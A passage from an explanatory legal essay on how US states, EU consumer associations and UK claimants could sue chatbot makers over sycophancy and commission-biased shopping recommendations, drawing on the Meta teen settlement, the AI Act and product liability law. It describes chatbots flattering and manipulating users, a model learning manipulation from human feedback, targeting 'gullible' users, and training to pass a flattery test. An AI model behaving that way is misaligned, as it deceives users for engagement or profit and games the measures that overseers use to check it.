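Newsroom America expects OpenAI to argue in the state cases that the people harmed were in crisis before they opened ChatGPT. That argument would be weaker against claims of diffuse manipulation, since people shopping for a kettle, for example, aren't in crisis. OpenAI is also likely to invoke the First Amendment, which could be a bigger obstacle for the states because an order to make a chatbot less agreeable would regulate what it says. However, the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so it would be less of an obstacle if a state challenged false advertising or secretly paid recommendations.

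### The settlement the states want to repeat

The states are using a strategy that has already worked against Meta. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on the company for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. A judge added $567 million in August, bringing the total to $942 million. This case was separate from the privacy suit in which New Mexico later won $25 billion.

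On August 26, 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, who had accused it of harming teenagers. Four of the states had taken the company to trial in Oakland less than ten days earlier. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The deal left lawsuits by individuals and school districts in place.

Meta will pay at least $12 billion, and up to $17.1 billion under some conditions, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026) in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. BNN Bloomberg puts the maximum at $18 billion. The guaranteed $12 billion is about $35 for every US resident, while Google's settlement over location tracking came to 25 cents per user. States can spend the money on after-school activities, youth mental health and similar programs, so it won't go directly to the teenagers who used the apps.

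Meta owes the extra $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent limits on teenage users and comparable payments. In that case Meta must also block teenagers for longer at night and tighten their daily time limit. Meta presumably agreed to pay more if its rivals are also restricted because it worried that teenagers would otherwise move to apps with looser rules. The condition gives the states another reason to pursue those rivals.

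A chatbot company might want a similar condition, because many users prefer flattery and could leave a more candid chatbot for a competitor's. A settlement that bound only OpenAI might therefore send those users to another chatbot that flatters them.

### What Meta has to change

The settlement limits teenagers' access and notifications at night and lets them switch to a chronological, non-personalized feed. For teenagers, Meta must hide like counts by default, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and show prompts to take a break. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified accuracy.

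Some of these changes suggest remedies for chatbots. A user could choose answers that don't draw on earlier conversations, much as a teenager can choose an unpersonalized feed. That might make it harder for a chatbot to adapt its persuasion to someone's weaknesses. It wouldn't remove a bias toward certain kettles, because that bias would be the same for every user. To address it, a court order or settlement would need to limit or ban the influence of commissions on recommendations.

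Critics think the settlement leaves too much of Meta's design unchanged. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that it doesn't address infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts as a user reaches the bottom of the page. Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, objects that it relies too heavily on parents when it should change the algorithms that keep children on the platforms. A chatbot settlement could also rely too heavily on parents. Parental controls don't protect adults, and parents who read their child's chats may not recognize flattery.

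Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee who testified against the company, wants it to prove that its changes work. That would be a better standard for sycophancy too. A company can add a break reminder in an afternoon, but if it were required to reduce flattery, it would have to measure how much its chatbot flatters users and keep working until that amount fell. The company and the states would first have to agree on how to measure flattery, and the company might then train its chatbot to do well on that particular test.

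### An auditor with access to the company's files

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on an independent auditor. The auditor will have access to the Meta staff, systems, raw data and internal communications needed to check whether the company is carrying out the settlement, and can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding.

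At a chatbot company, similar access would let an auditor see training rewards, logs and A/B tests without another lawsuit. If the access lasted for years, the auditor could also examine each new model as it came out. Litigation is too slow to keep up with new models, as when a large group of states sued Meta in 2023 and settled almost three years later.

The public may learn very little from Meta's auditor. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit focused on social media, says the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents then couldn't use the results to decide whether Instagram was safe enough for their children. If a report on a chatbot were confidential, regulators might learn how often it flattered people, but users and competing companies would not. Publishing overall rates of flattery or biased recommendations would solve much of this problem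 without exposing anyone's conversations.

Meta can also reject a proposed auditor, since both sides have to approve the choice. The auditor's job is to check compliance with the settlement's terms. If a settlement with a chatbot company covered suicide and children's data but didn't mention flattery or commissions, the auditor would have no duty to look for either, even with access to every training record.

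## Representative actions in Europe and the United Kingdom

If the kettle buyers lived in the European Union, a consumer association could sue the chatbot company on their behalf, even though the association itself had lost nothing.

The European Union's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 requires every member state to let approved bodies sue companies that break any of a long list of EU consumer protection laws. A state can approve public agencies as well as consumer associations. An association that wants to sue in another member state must be non-profit and independent of anyone with a financial interest in the case, and must have been active in consumer protection for at least 12 months.

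The association can ask for an order to stop the practice, for compensation, or for both. To get the order, it would only have to prove that the lean exists and that it breaks the law. It doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company acted intentionally or carelessly, and no consumer has to sign up. In the US, standing law would require a named buyer with a concrete injury.

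Proving that the lean exists would still be hard. Once an association has presented the evidence it could reasonably get, such as an audit, a court can order the company to disclose more evidence. But courts in most of continental Europe tend to order specific documents, whereas American discovery can cover whole categories of files. So an association might get the commission agreements but have much more trouble getting 20 million conversations.

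The rules on compensation and costs are less favourable to claimants. The directive gives consumers no new right to compensation, so the association has to rely on one in other EU or national law, and it can't use the directive to seek punitive damages. The losing side generally pays the winner's costs, so a small association that suspected a chatbot of steering users but couldn't prove it might have to pay the company's legal fees.

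### Signing up for €2

Member states can choose whether consumers must opt in to a suit for compensation or are included unless they opt out. Dutch law includes residents of the Netherlands unless they opt out. In Germany, consumers must enter their claims in a register. In France, they join after a court has found the company liable. Consumers who live outside the court's member state must always opt in.

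Suppose the chatbot's 100 million users in the EU lost an average of €2 each. If an association sues in Germany and 1% of them register, the company will owe about €2 million for a €200 million harm. If a Dutch association sues and 5 million of the users live in the Netherlands, the suit automatically covers their €10 million loss. The other 95 million would have to sign up to claim their €2, so for most users the order to stop would be worth more than the compensation.

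The Volkswagen diesel litigation roughly illustrates how much procedure can matter. The American settlement, for about 500,000 cars, was worth up to $14.7 billion, or $29,400 per car. Europe had about 8.5 million affected cars and no common system of collective suits. Group settlements in Germany in 2020 and the UK in 2022 totaled about €1 billion, or less than €120 for each affected car in Europe. The gap is also partly due to the American figure including government claims and to many European owners suing on their own.

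The directive was supposed to make European suits easier, and member states had to apply it from June 2023. But some have not yet written it into national law, according to the European Commission's explanatory page *Representative Actions Directive*.

### A ban on manipulation with a high threshold

The association also needs a law that the company has broken. The obvious candidate is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban applies when four conditions are met:

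- A company markets or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The resulting decision causes significant harm to a person or group, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also applies only when the harm is significant. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

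*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret some of these conditions broadly. Despite the word "purposefully", no human needs to have intended the manipulation. One of the Commission's examples is a model that learns manipulative techniques because they lead to better human feedback, which resembles what probably happened to GPT-4o in April 2025. But the guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company took suitable precautions. A company that had tested for sycophancy would have a better defence than OpenAI had then.

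The other conditions are much stricter. The influence has to be substantial, and a chatbot that recommends the high-commission kettle 55% of the time instead of 50% might not meet even that condition. The harm also has to be significant. The number of people affected and the build-up of effects over time are relevant, but the Commission adds that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case", a test that a loss of €2 does not meet.

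An association could argue that the Commission is wrong. The Act refers to significant harm to a "group of persons", and €200 million is a significant loss for a group. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that the guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

But the Commission has good reason to read the ban narrowly, because violations carry the AI Act's highest fines. If many tiny losses could add up to significant harm, almost any popular chatbot with a slight bias could expose its maker to a fine of up to 7% of turnover. The Court of Justice will probably require some serious harm to individuals.

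Flattery would fall under the ban more easily when it affects children, for whom the Commission sets a lower threshold, or when it makes someone seriously dependent on a chatbot. The ban does not cover a companion app that merely keeps people engaged. It would almost certainly not cover the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues tested, which kept people chatting for another minute or so.

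Older consumer law suits the kettle case better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading practices likely to make an average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. It doesn't require significant harm or proof that a particular buyer changed their mind. Since 2022 it has also banned search results that hide payments for a higher ranking, and an increased commission can count as a payment. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is a search result, but the two are similar enough to make this a serious argument.

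Flattery is harder to fit into consumer law because the user may not be buying anything. But the Commission thinks that continuing to use a service can be a decision the directive protects. An association could argue that hidden flattery misleads people into staying, though it would have to explain what was false or unfair about the flattery.

### When associations could start using the AI Act

Associations can sue only over laws on the directive's list. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to that list (European Commission, *Article 110*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, made this apply from July 27, 2026. The amendments entered into force the same day, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

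| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | February 2, 2025 |
| Link to representative actions | July 27, 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

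The last two dates are later than the original ones, but this matters little for diffuse manipulation because a shopping assistant isn't normally a high-risk system.

The Act itself gives users no right to damages. An association could ask a court to stop a banned practice, but it could win damages for users only under a national law that makes the company liable for breaking the ban.

Under another amendment, if one company makes both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office is now generally the only public body that can enforce the Act against it. National regulators usually still oversee a shopping assistant that a retailer builds on another company's model, unless the assistant is part of a very large online platform.

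The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems and order it to keep documents. Those powers would be very useful for finding hidden bias in a chatbot's answers, but the office can use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. An association therefore can't count on seeing the files, although the office must publish the main content of its decisions against companies.

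The law firm Simmons & Simmons expects more collective suits that follow findings by regulators (*AI x Dispute Resolution*, 2026). In such a suit, an association can use a final decision by a national court or authority as evidence. The directive doesn't mention decisions by EU bodies such as the AI Office, so it is less clear how much weight a judge would give them.

### Groups that nobody belongs to knowingly

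The AI Act refers repeatedly to "groups of persons" whom AI could harm, but a group as such can't claim compensation. EU law offers collective suits mainly to consumers, under the Representative Actions Directive, and to identifiable people whose data a company processes, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Someone who is neither may have no collective remedy, even if the AI Act recognizes the risk to them. The Act gives them only a right to complain to a regulator.

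AI systems widen this gap by creating new groups. A model might classify some people as "likely to respond to gambling ads". These people don't know they are in the group, and they may leave it when their behaviour changes. Some may be small business owners, who aren't consumers when they act for their business. If the developer found the pattern in anonymous data, data protection law didn't apply at that stage, but it may apply once the company uses the pattern on an identifiable person.

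Consumer associations can more easily get a court order protecting people affected by a violation than compensation for them. A German association sued Facebook over how it obtained users' consent to share their data with game makers, although no user had asked it to sue. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR lets member states allow such suits, and that the association didn't have to identify a user whose rights Facebook had violated. But the GDPR requires an association to have a person's authorization before it can claim compensation for them.

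This gap is narrower for chatbots than it first appears, because people who ask about kettles for their own kitchens are consumers, and many have accounts. Someone buying a kettle for the office would still be excluded, as would a voter affected by other people's chatbot conversations.

An association has to describe the group it wants compensation for. If a model had learned to single out some users as gullible, as in the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, those users would be consumers, but few would recognize themselves in the description "users the model treated as gullible". The association would have to find them through the company's logs.

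Cases against technology companies suggest that obtaining compensation is harder than getting a case heard. In the Netherlands, a foundation sued Oracle and Salesforce on behalf of about 10 million internet users, alleging that the companies had built advertising profiles without valid consent. An appeals court let the case proceed and was willing to consider privacy harm on that scale, provided that people could later be sorted into categories with different damages. The same approach could separate people who bought one product on a chatbot's recommendation from people who had followed a chatbot's advice for years.

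Another Dutch foundation, SOMI, sued TikTok and X in Berlin in February 2025. The suits combine data protection law, the EU's law on online platforms and the AI Act, and manipulation is part of the case against TikTok. SOMI filed more than 17 months before the AI Act was added to the directive's list. However, it could rely on the other laws, and German law allows collective suits over consumer claims generally. Simmons & Simmons expects more suits that combine laws like this.

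TikTok and X users have accounts, so SOMI doesn't face the problem of a group that exists only inside a model. It still has to persuade users to register, and it has to show that the companies' conduct harmed them. German law has become more favorable to data claims. In November 2024, Germany's highest civil court ruled that losing control of personal data is itself a harm, and suggested about €100 for a Facebook user whose details strangers had collected. The collection affected about 6 million Germans. Facebook's owner would owe €600 million if all of them claimed €100, but €10 million if only 100,000 registered.

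Broader rules on who can sue would help some of the people now left out. Trade unions, for example, could represent workers whom an employer's chatbot had manipulated. But such rules wouldn't lower the AI Act's threshold of significant harm or show which kettle buyers had lost money.

### Britain's refusal to pay everyone the same

The UK Supreme Court took a much stricter view of loss of control over personal data in Lloyd v Google (2021). Richard Lloyd, a former head of the consumer group Which?, sued on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users. He alleged that in 2011 and 2012 Google had secretly bypassed a privacy setting in Apple's Safari browser to track them for advertising. He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total.

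Lloyd used an old procedure that lets one person represent everyone with the "same interest" in a claim, without asking them to sign up. To avoid examining each person's browsing, he claimed only for the loss of control over their data that they all shared.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this. Under the data protection law of the time, a person could get compensation only if the breach had caused financial loss or distress. Treating everyone alike also weakened the claim, because the least that Google could have done to any member of the class was trivial. Some users might have visited only one website that carried its tracking.

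The same reasoning would defeat the kettle buyers' claim, because if 90 million of 100 million users lost nothing, the loss common to all 100 million is zero.

The judges suggested a two-stage trial, in which a court could first decide for everyone whether Google had broken the law, and individuals could then claim for their own losses. This might work for people with large losses, but it doesn't help when each claim is worth £2. The companies that finance such cases also have little reason to pay for the first stage, since it produces no money.

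In 2024 the Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to a claim for about 1.6 million hospital patients whose records had gone to Google's DeepMind to develop a medical app. The court could not say that every patient had a realistic claim without looking at their individual circumstances. In 2025, in a case about police officers' misdirected pension statements, the same court held that data protection claims don't have to reach a threshold of seriousness. That helps people with minor harm, but each officer was making an individual claim.

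A case about hidden commissions has gone better for claimants and is closer to the kettle example. Clients of a British patent and trademark firm allegedly didn't know that it received commissions for passing their renewals to another company. In 2024 the Court of Appeal let one claimant represent the others. Since a claim to a secret commission doesn't depend on the client's loss, a court may not need to ask what each client would otherwise have done.

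Claimants would have difficulty showing that a chatbot company is the user's agent. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that car dealers who took hidden commissions from lenders owed their customers no duty of loyalty, because a dealer is plainly trying to sell a car for its own benefit. A retailer's shopping assistant looks much like the car dealer, while an independent chatbot that promises impartial advice is more like the patent firm.

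### Opt-out suits for competition claims only

Since 2015, the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal has been able to let one person sue on behalf of everyone in the UK who hasn't opted out. It can also award a total sum without calculating each person's loss, similar to the lump sum that an American appeals court refused in the "light" cigarette case. This procedure would be ideal for the kettle buyers, but the tribunal hears only competition claims. Simmons & Simmons note that the UK has no general opt-out regime for harm to consumers or harm from AI.

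The regime took a long time to produce a win at trial. In the first opt-out case to reach judgment, in December 2024, the tribunal found that the telecoms company BT's landline prices had been excessive but not unfair, so customers got nothing. In October 2025 it ruled that Apple had abused its dominance by overcharging app developers, who had passed part of the cost on to their customers. Apple could owe up to £1.5 billion.

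Critics make the same complaint about lawyers as in the US, and also make it about the investors who finance the suits. A suit against Mastercard on behalf of about 46 million people sought £14 billion when it began in 2016. It settled in 2025 for £200 million, or a little over £4 per person before costs. In a case about train fares, passengers claimed only about £216,000 of a settlement worth up to £25 million. The UK government began a review of the regime in August 2025, partly because of its cost to business.

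Defenders of the regime reply, as they do in the US, that almost nobody would sue alone over such small sums. They have a point, and the train case is a better argument for automatic payments than for abolishing the regime. The Mastercard case is harder to defend, because either the original claim was greatly inflated or the company paid far too little to settle it.

Lawyers can sometimes frame other kinds of harm as competition claims. In 2024 the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal let a suit against Meta go ahead on behalf of about 45 million Facebook users. The suit alleges that Meta abused its dominance by making people hand over too much data to use the service. Lawyers could bring a similar suit accusing a dominant chatbot company of using its position to steer shoppers. But dominance might be difficult to prove because chatbot companies compete hard with one another, and some forms of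 manipulation, such as flattery, have little to do with competition.

A regulator may be the better route for British kettle buyers. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers.

### Psychological injury under the new product law

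The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas families suing OpenAI in California still have to argue that point. The previous law will still cover older models, but companies replace models so often that this won't matter for long.

The directive covers death and physical injury, damage to property, loss of data and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Someone could therefore claim for diagnosed depression caused by a chatbot, even without a physical injury.

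It also makes defects easier to prove. If the injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court will also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered, and Article 5 might count as such a rule.

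When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, an injured person may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can still try to disprove either one. These rules could help users injured by flattery that emerged from training, since they wouldn't necessarily have to explain how the model learned it.

The old directive excluded property damage below €500. The new one drops that limit, so small claims are possible, but only for the listed kinds of harm. A kettle buyer who paid €2 too much has suffered a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover. It also doesn't cover someone who fell out with a friend after a chatbot took their side, unless a doctor would recognize the effect on their mental health as an injury. If flattery caused such an injury in one of every 10,000 users, only 10,000 of 100 million users could claim.

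The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence easier to prove, including for some losses that product liability doesn't cover, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. A European who made a bad investment because a chatbot flattered them still has to rely on consumer law or their own country's ordinary negligence rules.
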